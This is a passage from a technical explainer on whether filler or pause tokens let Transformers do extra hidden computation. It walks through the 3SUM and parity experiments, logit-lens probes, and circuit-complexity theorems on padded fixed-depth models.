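Adding the pairs first makes the task easier. Three vectors sum to zero exactly when one cancels the sum of the other two, so it is enough to list the pair sums and look for a vector that cancels each one.

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Vector needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
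| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

In a chain of thought, the model would write out the six sums in this order and then the answer. If dots replace the sums, the model has to hold the sums in its internal vectors at the dot positions. Pfau and colleagues describe how it could do this. In one layer, attention at each dot fetches two of the inputs, and the feed-forward network adds them. In the next layer, attention at each dot searches the list for a third vector that cancels the sum. The answer position then attends to all the dots and outputs True if any found a match. The dots are identical symbols, so only a dot's position can determine which pair it handles.

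No dot depends on another dot's result. A list of twelve inputs would take 66 dots instead of six, but the number of layers would stay the same.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis that no algorithm can solve 3SUM on n integers in substantially fewer than n² steps. This does not affect the experiment by Pfau and colleagues, which tested what a small network can learn to do in one forward pass rather than how fast an algorithm can run on long lists.

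### Training with dots and without

The model was a scaled-down Llama with 34 million parameters, four layers, six attention heads and vectors of 384 numbers. Pfau and colleagues trained it on 10 million examples and tested it on 2,000. Models with dots went through the training data five times, while models that had to answer immediately went through it 25 times, so that too little training would not explain a low score.

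Each input vector took up a single position, with its digits and its place in the list coded explicitly. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual. If they had spelled the vectors out digit by digit, they would have needed longer lists and two to four times as much computation to produce the same effect.

The models with dots trained on examples of two kinds. Half had the written chain of pair sums between the input and the answer, and the other half had dots in place of the chain. The tests used only dots. The written chain had about two tokens per pair, so there were also about two dots per pair. For example, a list of 14 inputs has 91 pairs and came with 184 dots.

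On lists of six three-digit vectors, models learned the task with or without dots. On longer lists, dots helped. At length 12, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, a score Pfau and colleagues describe as close to random. Dots also helped when they kept the length fixed and added digits. The benefit began at six digits per vector for lists of eight vectors, and at three digits for lists of ten. The number of dots depended only on the length of the list, so problems with more digits did not get more dots.

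Pfau and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference in what the two models could compute with the best possible weights. Their evidence is that the same network learns shorter lists without dots, which suggests that the data format is not the problem. However, they also take a rough calculation from earlier work on Match3, by which even a Transformer with 10 million parameters might handle lists of up to 10,000 inputs. They dismiss this figure as far too generous for models that have to learn the task. If it is even roughly right, though, weights that solve the task for twelve inputs without dots exist, and training did not find them. The dots would then have made an already possible solution easier to learn.

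The comparison also doesn't fully control for training data. Half of the training examples for the models with dots contained worked pair sums, while the models without dots at length 12 trained only on questions and answers. In the experiments with more digits, the baseline trained partly on written reasoning, but that reasoning didn't list the pairs. A stricter control would train a model on the pair sums and then make it answer immediately. Pfau and colleagues tried something similar on their other task, and adding chains of thought to the training data of the model without dots lowered its score. This makes it less likely that the worked examples alone produced the gap on 3SUM.

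### Looking for the sums

To find out whether a model was computing anything useful at the dot positions, Pfau and colleagues took one trained on lists of 14 three-digit vectors and froze all of it except the final attention layer. They retrained that layer to give the answer from a reduced number of dots, and repeated this with different numbers. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer could use 60% of them.

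Pfau and colleagues expected accuracy to level off early, since the model had about twice as many dots as pairs. The task also has some redundancy. A matching triple, such as B, C and D in the example, can be found from any of its three pairs, so a model can miss some pairs and still find the match.

Pfau and colleagues ran a control to check whether the retrained layer was solving the problem on its own, with the extra dots only giving it more room to do so. They repeated the test on a model trained with dots on lists of ten single digits, a task that another model had solved perfectly without dots. The retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. The test therefore doesn't make dots look useful to a model that doesn't need them. In the harder task, the vectors at the dots did contain information that helped determine the answer, although the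 test cannot confirm that each dot held the sum of one pair.

In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) tried to read the hidden steps directly. Bharadwaj trained a model of the same design on a mixture of dots and written reasoning and examined it with the logit lens. This method takes the operation that turns a model's final vector into token probabilities and applies it to the vectors from earlier layers. In the first two layers, the most likely tokens were mainly digits from the problem and its intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear among the top predictions in layer 3 and dominated in layer 4, but the digits often became the second most likely tokens.

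Bharadwaj then changed how the model generated text. Whenever the most likely token was a dot, the program took the most likely token other than a dot and continued from there. This produced a readable sequence of reasoning steps. According to Bharadwaj's forum post of the same title, the model's True or False answers always matched those it had given with dots. Replacing the dots with random tokens produced fewer matching answers.

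Bharadwaj concludes that the model works out the steps in its early layers and then overwrites them with dots. The layer-by-layer predictions support this, but the matching answers add little evidence. Once the program replaces a dot with a digit, the model reads that digit as input for everything that follows, so it is using an ordinary chain of thought, as half of its training examples taught it to do. Its success shows that it can solve the problem when the steps are written out, but doesn't show whether it went through the same steps when it produced only dots.

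The training mixture also makes it less surprising that the digits rank second. The model had learned to put either a dot or a reasoning token at these positions, so a reasoning token naturally ranks second to the dot. A commenter on the forum post argued that because each dot replaced exactly one token, training did not push the model to reorganise its computation into something harder to read. They suggested testing whether the steps could still be recovered if the model were given fewer dots than steps, or random symbols instead of dots.

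Bharadwaj's model may not have needed the dots. The paper describes lists of seven three-digit vectors, only one vector longer than the lists that Pfau and colleagues' models solved without dots. (The sample outputs, however, appear to go through the pairs of a ten-item list.) Without a matching model trained to answer immediately, the experiment can show that a model keeps traces of the written steps at its dots, but not that those traces raised its accuracy.

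### Dots that come after the question

3SUM is difficult because there are more pairs to add than input positions. Pfau and colleagues designed another task, 2SUM-Transform, in which the difficulty comes from the order of the input. The model has to count the pairs of vectors that sum to zero, which a standard Transformer can do in one forward pass. But a program first shifts every digit in the vectors by some amount. If the shift for a digit is 3, a 5 becomes an 8. The program picks one of ten fixed sets of shifts for each problem, and only the last token of the input identifies the set.

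The model processes tokens from left to right, so its computations at the input vectors can't use that last token. Without added positions, it would have to either compare the disguised vectors under all ten possible sets of shifts or wait until the end, then undo the shifts and compare all the pairs at a single position. Positions added after the last token can divide this work, since each can access both the vectors and the shifts.

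In the written chain of thought, the model copies each disguised vector and follows it with the original. The version with dots has a dot in place of each original. The copies only repeat what is already in the input, though they aren't strictly blank. The number of added tokens grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas in 3SUM it grows with the square of the length.

| Between the input and the answer | Accuracy on 2SUM-Transform |
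|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Copied input with dots | 93.6% |
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| (Always giving the most common answer) | 63% |

The dots provided about 90% of chain of thought's advantage over answering immediately. Models reached 75% during their first pass through the training data, so the model without dots, at 78.7%, had apparently learned little beyond which answers are common. The scores are the best of five runs for each type of data, and the runs varied considerably, so the scores indicate what a model can achieve with dots rather than what a typical run would produce.

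The set-up resembles a long document followed by a question about it, where a left-to-right model has to process the document before the question appears. This benefit probably doesn't explain the large SQuAD gain that Goyal and colleagues found, since their model used two-way attention within the prompt and could already use the question when processing the passage.

### What the models could not learn from

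When Pfau and colleagues removed the written chains from the training data, the advantage of dots disappeared. They trained three models from different random starting points on lists of 14 three-digit vectors, with only dots between the question and the answer. All three stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than models that answered immediately. Yet in the frozen-model test, which used the same model design and list length, the dots contained enough information for at least 98% accuracy. The architecture could solve the problem, but training with only dots didn't teach it how.

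A written chain gives the model a target at every step. For a list of 14 vectors, it contains 91 pair results, and the training loss penalises errors in each of them. With dots, the only informative target is the final True or False. If that answer is wrong, the loss gives little information about which pair the model should have added at a given dot. A trainer cannot supply more informative targets for the dots, because the correct output at a dot is always a dot, whatever the model has computed there. Models trained on both kinds of sequence could learn from the written chains how to add the pairs, and then do the same at the dots.

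Written reasoning helped in this way only if it was parallelizable, like the chain of pair sums, meaning that the model can compute every step directly from the input, in any order or all at once. Pfau and colleagues compared this chain with one they call instance-adaptive, in which the outcome of one step determines what comes next. For the inputs A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the instance-adaptive chain checks the first digits of each triple and continues only with triples whose first digits sum to zero modulo 10. A, B and C pass, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, but their second digits add up to 12, so the chain records a 2. B, C and D also pass, and their second digits add up to 10, so the answer is True.

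Ruling out most triples by their first digits is closer to how a person would do the task than writing down all 66 pair sums for a list of twelve vectors. But a model that has learned this method from written examples relies on reading its earlier results back from the text. When dots replace the text, the model can't do this and would have to discover the method of adding pairs on its own.

Pfau and colleagues trained nine models on a mixture of dots and instance-adaptive chains, with lists of 10, 12 or 14 vectors. Eight did no better with dots than models that answered immediately. The ninth, trained on lists of 10, scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it had probably found a solution that made little use of them. The models went through the data ten times, a number that Pfau and colleagues call arbitrary, and much longer training might have changed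 the outcome.

Theoretical work also suggests that extra space helps a learner little without guidance on how to use it. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define a task's globality as roughly the smallest number of input tokens that together give any usable hint about the answer. For example, if a graph forms either one large ring or two rings of half the size, someone who sees fewer edges than a small ring contains can't tell which it is. They conjecture that Transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks whose globality grows with the input. They prove this for a variant of the ring task under simplifying assumptions, and extend the result to models that write extra tokens without training on what to write. In their experiments, models could learn such tasks from supervised intermediate steps, provided that each step depended on only a few earlier tokens.

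The theory doesn't fully explain the failure on 3SUM, which has low globality because three vectors that sum to zero are enough to settle the answer. But a list of 14 vectors contains 364 triples, so any particular triple provides only a very weak hint. A closer parallel is a result for parity, another task that is hard to learn from answers alone. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can learn parity if training replaces the written steps with blank positions in stages.

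### Could ordinary text teach the same skill?

The learning failure gave Pfau and colleagues a reason to doubt that language models would learn to use blank positions from ordinary text. They argued that the text would have to contain enough problems that divide into independent parts and also show how to solve them in parallel. Most written reasoning instead builds each step on earlier findings, and models trained on such reasoning in the instance-adaptive experiments did not learn to use the dots.

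The chains that did work were also far more regular than human writing. They listed the same pairs in the same order for every problem, so each position always had the same role. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* notes that the models also had specially coded positions to help them, and even then they learned to use dots for only one type of problem.

However, Pfau and colleagues point out that any text in the training data can act as filler, not only dots, if it is easy to predict and comes before something difficult. When a writer restates a question before answering it, for example, the model can start computing the answer while it processes the restatement. The training loss on the answer then reinforces any computation there that helps predict it. They cite earlier studies which found that the vectors at one token already contribute to predictions several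 tokens later. They also warn that larger models might not fail as the models of 2023 did.

Later results justified the warning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt reported in December 2025 that several large models did better on maths problems with filler text, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes this benefit as emerging without filler-specific training. So models don't always need the dense supervision that the 34-million-parameter models needed to benefit from filler, although nobody has established which part of the large models' training took its place.

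Finetuning a model on filler from another model that benefits from it doesn't seem to teach the first model to benefit too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes finetuning the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on arithmetic problems with filler sequences generated by Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from them. The filler was either counting or rows of dots, and some runs included only problems that Opus had solved with filler. Qwen learned to reproduce the sequences, but its accuracy rose just as much when it answered without them.

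## What pause tokens provably add at a fixed depth

A network that fails on 3SUM without dots might still succeed with weights that training didn't find. Theorems can settle this because they cover every choice of weights. When Pfau and colleagues ran their experiments, theorists knew that a Transformer with blank positions stays within TC0, but not whether it could solve every problem in TC0, or even every problem in the smaller class AC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) prove that it can solve every problem in TC0 if its arithmetic is precise enough and the number of blank positions can grow as any power of the input length.

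### Circuits that are shallow but too large

An attention head compares every position with the others, so it makes about n² comparisons for n tokens. More heads and layers multiply this by a constant, but the total still grows only with the square of the input length.

Circuits in AC0 and TC0 have no such limit, because their size can grow as any fixed power of n. For a 100-bit input, a circuit with n⁵ gates has 10 billion gates but may be only three gates deep. An ordinary Transformer has enough layers for this circuit but can't do enough work in each layer. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives this as the reason most earlier theorems showed only that circuits of some class can do everything a Transformer does, not that a Transformer can do everything those circuits do.

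Padding lifts the limit on the size of the computation. With 10,000 blank positions after a 100-token input, each head makes about 100 million comparisons per layer instead of 10,000, and longer padding allows more. Since the blank positions all contain the same symbol, each proof has to show how a blank's place in the sequence can determine what the model computes there.

### A pause for every gate and every wire

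London and Kanade append one pause token for each gate and one for each wire of an arbitrary circuit. The position codes store the circuit's wiring diagram. The code for a wire's pause contains the address of the gate or input bit that the wire comes from, and the code for a gate's pause contains the gate's type.

Two Transformer layers then simulate one circuit layer. In the first, attention at each wire's pause token copies the value from the address in its code. In the second, attention at each gate's pause token averages the values on the wires leading into that gate, and the feed-forward network turns the average into a 0 or a 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if the average is above zero. For an AND gate, the wires flip their values first, so the gate outputs 1 if the average is zero, which means every original input was 1. A NOT gate has a single wire, which flips its value, and the gate outputs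 the result.

For example, a circuit with four gates can test whether exactly one of two bits is 1. Gate A is the OR of the two bits, gate B is their AND, gate C is NOT B, and gate D is the AND of A and C. The circuit has seven wires, so the Transformer needs 11 pauses. With the input bits 1 and 0, it computes the following:

| Transformer layers | Gate | Values copied to its wires | Values after any flipping | Average | Output |
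|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A (OR) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | B (AND) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | C (NOT B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | D (A AND C) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gates C and D have pause tokens from the start, but the values at those positions are meaningless until their input gates have been computed. Later layers overwrite these values. The pause tokens follow the order of the circuit, so each gate's inputs lie to its left and the causal mask doesn't block them.

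A circuit with three layers of gates needs six Transformer layers, however many gates and wires it has. Adding gates side by side only adds pauses, but making the circuit deeper adds Transformer layers. The construction is wasteful because it also uses pauses for wires, which can far outnumber gates.

### Why precision separates AC0 from TC0

How much the pauses can compute depends on how many bits the model uses for each number. London and Kanade consider constant precision, where the number of bits stays the same however long the input is, and logarithmic precision, where it grows with the logarithm of the input length. Logarithmic precision provides enough bits to count the input's positions. A million positions, for example, need about 20 bits.

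The model uses saturating arithmetic, in which any result too large for the number format becomes the largest number the format can represent. If that number is about 16 and the smallest positive one is 1/16, a gate with a million wires can't compute a true average. Attention should divide by a million, but the total it divides by stops near 16, so each wire gets a weight of about 1/16. A single 1 among the million values still makes the result positive, which is enough for an OR gate. But the result stops growing near 16 once about 255 wires carry a 1, so the gate can't distinguish 300 ones from 600,000, as a majority vote would require.

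With logarithmic precision, the average is accurate enough to compare with a threshold such as one half. The same two-layer procedure can then simulate threshold gates, which are allowed in TC0 circuits but not in AC0 circuits.

London and Kanade also prove that these models can do no more than the circuits. Operations on two constant-precision numbers have only finitely many cases, so a small circuit can store them in a table. AC0 circuits can also add up long lists of such numbers if the sum saturates, meaning that it stops at the maximum value. With logarithmic precision, the additions need TC0. The AC0 result depends on saturation because, if sums wrapped around to zero instead, the model could do modular addition, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

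| Precision | Without padding | With polynomial padding |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Part of AC0 | Exactly AC0 |
| Logarithmic | Within TC0, possibly all of it | Exactly TC0 |

Real models have a fixed number of bits and a maximum input length, so neither case describes them exactly. London and Kanade note that 32-bit numbers are precise enough for the logarithmic case at any realistic input length. But many deployed models use 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and for them the constant case may be more relevant. The precision of the activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, matters most. If only the stored weights have low precision, the model can still reach TC0, as long as its feed-forward networks can apply exact thresholds.

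### What "strictly" covers

The table's last column lists what a Transformer can compute with pause tokens, but a model without them might be able to compute the same things. London and Kanade use a counting argument to prove that pause tokens are necessary at constant precision. A circuit with at most about nᵏ gates, for some fixed k, can simulate a constant-precision Transformer without pause tokens. By a classical theorem, some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. A constant-precision Transformer therefore needs pause tokens to solve those problems, and with enough of them it can.

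This proof allows a different, hand-built model for each input length, with no rule connecting them. Theorists call such families non-uniform and regard them as unrealistically powerful, because a designer could store the answer to an unsolvable problem in them, one input length at a time. London and Kanade also prove a weaker result for uniform families, in which a simple program generates the model for every length. This result compares models with the same number of layers and gives the padded ones a quasi-polynomial number of pauses, such as 2 to the power of (log₂ n)² for an input of n bits, which is about 10³⁰ pauses when n is 1,024.

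No one has proved that pause tokens add power at logarithmic precision. A proof would require a problem in TC0 that provably needs large enough circuits, and no such problem is known. The best lower bounds that London and Kanade cite for the number of wires grow only slightly faster than n, while a circuit that simulates a single attention layer needs at least n² wires. It therefore remains possible that a Transformer with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 without pauses. Svete and colleagues conjecture that it can't, unless circuits of some fixed polynomial size are enough for all of TC0. The word "strictly" in the title of London and Kanade's paper therefore applies only to constant precision.

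### A pause for every combination of positions

Merrill and Sabharwal reach TC0 in a different way. Their model uses a single set of weights for all input lengths and no position codes, since a causally masked model can compute positions from attention. They idealise attention so that each head attends only to the highest-scoring positions and averages them if several are tied.

Merrill and Sabharwal start from logical formulas instead of circuits. A formula's variables stand for positions in the input, and it can contain phrases such as "for some position i", "for every position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". By a 1990 theorem, these formulas describe exactly the problems in a uniform version of TC0. If a formula has k variables and the input has n positions, the variables can take nᵏ combinations of values. Merrill and Sabharwal assign one pause to each combination.

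Take the input "abba" and the statement that every letter also occurs somewhere else in the string. As a formula, it says that for every position i there is a different position j with the same letter. Two variables over four positions give 16 combinations, so the model gets 16 pauses. It evaluates the formula from the inside out:

1. At each pause, the model works out i and j from the pause's number, by division with remainder.
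2. Attention fetches the letters at positions i and j, and the feed-forward network checks whether they match and whether i and j differ. For i = 1, this is true only at the pause where j = 4.
3. To deal with "there is a position j", attention at each pause averages the results over all pauses with the same i. For i = 1, the average is 1/4. Anything above 1/8 means that at least one j works.
4. To deal with "for every position i", attention averages again, this time over the values of i. The average is 1, and anything above 7/8 means that every i passes.

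The number of layers depends on how deeply the phrases in the formula are nested, which doesn't change with the length of the input. The number of pauses does:

| Input length | 1 variable | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

A formula with three variables thus needs a million pauses for an input of 100 tokens, and attention over a million positions requires about a trillion comparisons per head in each layer. Goyal and colleagues used at most 50 pauses in their main experiments, so their gains cannot come from anything like the full construction.

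These figures are for the general method, and particular problems can need much less padding. A direct formula for 3SUM would have three variables, yet one blank position per pair of inputs is enough, because attention can search for the third vector. Svete and colleagues point out that the existing constructions don't establish the minimum padding a given problem needs. An engineer therefore can't use the theorems to determine whether 50 pauses should help with a particular task.

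### Which assumptions matter

The two constructions rest on different idealisations, so their agreement could be a coincidence. Svete and colleagues varied the assumptions one at a time and found that most of them make no difference once a model has polynomial padding. Ordinary softmax attention and idealised attention give the same classes. Raising precision beyond logarithmic doesn't enlarge the class, and neither does letting vector length grow as a power of n. The class depends only on whether precision is constant or grows, and on how many layers the input passes through, including repeated layers when a model uses looping.

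The number of entries in a position's vector, multiplied by the number of bits per entry, must also grow at least as fast as log n, because otherwise the model can't tell n positions apart. What the model can compute also depends on whether those bits come from longer vectors or higher precision. A model with small vectors and logarithmic precision reaches TC0, while one with logarithmically long vectors and constant precision reaches only AC0. Two numbers per position can be enough to store an address as a point on a circle, if they are precise enough to keep neighbouring points apart.

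These results make it less likely that the theorems depend on some peculiarity of the idealised models, but two doubts remain. First, Svete and colleagues use fixed-point numbers in all their models, and they warn that the results may not carry over to the floating-point numbers that most actual models use. Second, a construction can store part of the computation in its position codes. London and Kanade's position codes contain the entire circuit, whereas those in a trained language model encode only where a token is. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this second problem because it stores the formula in the weights.

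### Parity and the causal mask

London and Kanade also tested whether transformers can learn to use pauses through training. The task was parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity for strings of every length, but threshold circuits can with two layers of gates. Gate k in the first layer outputs 1 if the string contains at least k ones. For the string 10110, which has three ones, the first three gates output 1 and the other two output 0. The second layer alternately adds and subtracts these outputs, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and a result of 1 means the number of ones is odd.

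Each first-layer gate has to see the whole string. In a causally masked Transformer, only the last token can, so the other positions can't act as gates. If n pauses follow the string, every one of them can see all of it. Attention at pause k can take the average of the bits, and the feed-forward network can compare it with k/n. London and Kanade suggest that some of the benefit of pauses comes from getting around the mask in this way. (For a string of 100 bits, this takes 100 pauses. Their general construction would use 10,201, nearly all of them for wires.)

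Merrill and Sabharwal prove more generally that a causally masked model can reproduce everything an unmasked model with the same number of layers does, if it gets one block of pauses per layer, each as long as the prompt. Each block attends to the block before it, one layer down, and so has access to the entire input. For a 24-layer model and a 500-token prompt, this construction uses 12,000 pauses.

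The parity experiment used a two-layer network with four attention heads and 32-dimensional vectors. London and Kanade trained separate models for seven string lengths from 20 to 300 bits, with 500,000 training strings for each length, and averaged test accuracy over three random initializations. They compared a causally masked model without pauses, the same model with n pauses, and a model with neither pauses nor a mask.

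None of these models learned anything from the final answer alone. Their accuracy stayed at chance at every length, with or without pauses. London and Kanade therefore added hint labels, which are extra targets that the model has to predict at other positions during training. The labels were not the same for every model. For the string 10110, they would be:

| Model | Hint labels | Position of the labels | Result |
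|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, no pauses | 1 1 0 1 1 (parity of the bits so far) | Input bits | At chance by 100 bits |
| No mask, no pauses | 1 1 1 0 0 (at least 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 ones) | Input bits | Near-perfect up to 200 bits |
| Causal mask, n pauses | 1 1 1 0 0 (at least 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 ones) | Pauses | Better than removing the mask |

Comparing the first and third models is not a fair test of pauses, because the third also had much more helpful hints. The threshold labels divide parity into simple counting questions. In a random string of 100 bits, changing one bit alters the answer to "are there more than 50 ones?" only about 8% of the time. The running parities do not simplify the task in this way, since the label at bit 60 is the answer to a 60-bit parity problem. In a written chain of thought, the model could read the previous parity, but here it is only trained to predict the labels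 and cannot read them, and two layers are too few to pass a result from bit to bit.

London and Kanade chose different hints because a masked model can't compute the thresholds for the whole string before the last token. But it can compute the share of ones so far at every position, and a counting hint of that kind would have been much closer to what the pause model received. Another useful control would be a model with pauses trained on the running parities. Without such controls, the collapse by 100 bits can't be attributed to the missing pauses alone.

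The comparison between the pause model and the unmasked model is cleaner, since both learned from the same threshold labels. Removing the mask was enough to solve the task up to 200 bits, which supports the causal-mask explanation. London and Kanade think pauses helped further because separate positions make it easier to organise intermediate results. Each position in the unmasked model has to represent both its own input bit and a threshold for the whole string, while the pause model can represent these at different positions. However, the pause model also had twice as many positions, and with three runs per length and no error bars it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

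### What training finds

Transformers can compute parity without pauses. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) reviews several constructions that do so, including a two-layer one by Yang and colleagues that works with a causal mask. That construction relies on idealised attention and on a form of normalisation that rules out ordinary training. The paper's new construction removes these assumptions and uses ordinary softmax attention, but it has four layers.

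One layer is provably never enough to compute parity. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in an input that would each change the output if flipped. For parity this is n, the input length, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a one-layer Transformer it grows only about as fast as the square root of n. Pauses can't help a one-layer model because attention at the answer position reads the pause positions before the model has computed anything at them.

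So the parity experiment provides evidence about training, not about what a Transformer can represent. Sensitivity also helps explain why the training is so hard. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that when a Transformer's weights change by a tiny random amount, the expected change in its output on long inputs is at least roughly proportional to the average sensitivity divided by the input length n. That ratio is 1 for parity at every length, but for a majority vote it shrinks towards zero as the input grows. Almost any small step away from weights that compute parity therefore gives a model that fails on long strings. Gradient descent, which takes many small steps, is unlikely to find such weights.

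*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) concludes that a Transformer with randomly chosen weights almost surely fails to recognise parity once the strings are long enough. The same holds for the parity of a fixed number of the bits. The paper cautions that tests on strings of moderate length may not reveal these failures.

Hahn and Rofin also found that the difficulty disappears when the model can write down intermediate results, because each step then depends on only a few bits. Threshold hints probably help for a similar reason, since they also replace one very sensitive function with many less sensitive ones. The pauses give the model a place to compute the thresholds, but in this experiment the model learned from the labels to use the pauses this way.

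Neither London and Kanade nor Svete and colleagues claim that training would find the weights in their constructions.

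## Problems that need more layers however many pauses are added

Whether pauses can replace extra layers depends on the problem. They can if a parallel method can solve the problem in far fewer rounds than working step by step, as with finding the result of a series of shuffles.

### Eight shuffles in three rounds

Five cups stand in a row, and someone shuffles them eight times. A five-digit code describes each shuffle. The first digit is the place to which the cup in place 1 moves, the second digit is the place to which the cup in place 2 moves, and so on. The code 21345, for example, swaps the first two cups and leaves the others alone. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation. The eight shuffles are

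21345, 13245, 12435, 12354, 23451, 21345, 32145, 12354

and the task is to find where the cup that started in place 1 ends up.

The obvious method is to follow the cup. It moves from place 1 to places 2, 3, 4 and 5, back to 1, and then to 2, where it stays for the last two shuffles. This takes eight lookups, and each depends on the result of the one before.

The other method combines neighbouring shuffles before working out where the cup is. Doing 21345 and then 13245 moves a cup from place 1 to place 2 and then to place 3. A cup in place 2 moves to place 1, and a cup in place 3 moves to place 2, so the pair is equivalent to the single shuffle 31245. The four pairs are independent, so a model can combine them all at the same time, then combine the results in the same way.

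| Round | Shuffles covered by each result | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 31245, 12534, 13452, 32154 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 51234, 31542 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 23154 |

The final code starts with a 2, so the cup from place 1 ends up in place 2, as before.

A Transformer could hold the seven combined shuffles at seven blank positions after the input. In the first round, attention at each of four blanks fetches two neighbouring shuffles, and the feed-forward network looks up their combination. Five cups allow 120 different shuffles, so the lookup table has 14,400 entries. Two more blanks combine the four results, and the last blank combines those two. (With so few shuffles, the input positions themselves have enough room for these results, so the blanks are only a convenience.)

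The tree saves rounds by doing more lookups. Following one cup takes eight lookups. The tree combines two shuffles at a time, which takes five lookups, one for each cup, so its seven combinations take 35. Most of these lookups don't affect the answer, because they track cups that nobody asked about.

### Why the tree outgrows the stack

Each round halves the number of shuffles, so n shuffles take about log₂ n rounds. That is 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with n, but a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. If each round takes one layer, a 12-layer model can combine 4,096 shuffles in this way. One more shuffle would need a thirteenth layer, however many blank positions were added.

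A model could avoid the tree if it had enough blanks. It could use each blank to check whether one possible route of the cup is consistent with all eight shuffles. Exactly one route is, and the answer position reads the cup's final place from it. This takes the same number of layers however many shuffles there are. But eight shuffles allow 390,625 routes, and each further shuffle multiplies the number by five, so twenty shuffles would need about 95 trillion blanks.

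So width can always replace depth if width is unlimited, but the theorems allow only polynomial padding. That is enough to list every route only for short stretches, whose length grows with log n. Processing one stretch per round reduces the number of rounds from about log n to about log n divided by log log n, which still grows with n.

### A depth limit that needs no conjecture

London and Kanade prove that pauses cannot fully make up for missing layers in models with constant precision. For any number of layers l, there is a larger number m such that m-layer models can solve a problem that no l-layer model can, even when both have polynomially many pauses.

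The proof uses circuits to simulate Transformers and Transformers to simulate circuits. Two Transformer layers can simulate one layer of AND, OR and NOT gates, so deeper Transformers can run deeper circuits. Conversely, a circuit with some fixed number of gate layers can simulate any l-layer Transformer with polynomial padding. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that each additional layer of gates makes new problems solvable with polynomially many gates. Some problem therefore needs one more layer of gates than the circuits that simulate l-layer Transformers have. No l-layer Transformer with polynomial padding can solve that problem, but a sufficiently deep Transformer can.

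Håstad's problems can be pictured as games in which two players take turns for a fixed number of moves, and the input lists the winner for every possible final position. The task is to decide whether the first player can force a win. This requires an OR gate to check whether the first player has some winning move and an AND gate to check that the move wins against every reply, so each turn takes one layer of gates. A circuit with one fewer layer would need exponentially many gates.

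Håstad also showed how quickly the cost rises when a circuit loses layers. With d layers of AND and OR gates, computing the parity of n bits takes roughly

2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates,

up to a constant factor in the exponent. For a million bits, the exponent is about 32 with five layers, 100 with four and 1,000 with three. Ignoring the constant, going from five layers to four raises the number of gates from a few billion to about 10³⁰.

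London and Kanade's result doesn't imply that 25 layers can solve a problem that 24 can't, because m may be much larger than l. Suppose simulating one Transformer layer takes ten layers of gates. A 240-layer circuit can then simulate a 24-layer Transformer, and Håstad's theorem gives a problem that needs a circuit with 241 layers. The general construction solves that problem with 482 Transformer layers, but the proof doesn't show whether a model with fewer layers could also solve it.

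Constant-precision models also provably fail at the cup problem. A string of bits can be turned into a series of shuffles by replacing each 1 with 21345, which swaps the first two cups, and each 0 with 12345, which moves nothing. The cup from place 1 then ends up in place 2 exactly when the number of ones is odd. For example, 10110 becomes three swaps and two shuffles that move nothing, so the cup ends up in place 2. A model that could combine any number of shuffles could therefore compute parity. Parity is outside AC0, so no polynomial number of pauses makes this possible at constant precision.

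No one has proved a similar depth limit for logarithmic precision, again because strong lower bounds for threshold circuits are missing. Even for two layers of threshold gates, the best lower bounds stayed below n² gates for about a decade, until *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proved a larger one. A superpolynomial bound is much further off. Some fixed number of layers could therefore be enough for everything in TC0, in which case a deeper padded model of fixed depth would gain nothing.

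### Limits that rest on conjectures

To show that a padded fixed-depth model with logarithmic precision cannot solve a problem, we must show that the problem lies outside TC0. For the natural candidates, this depends on unproved conjectures.

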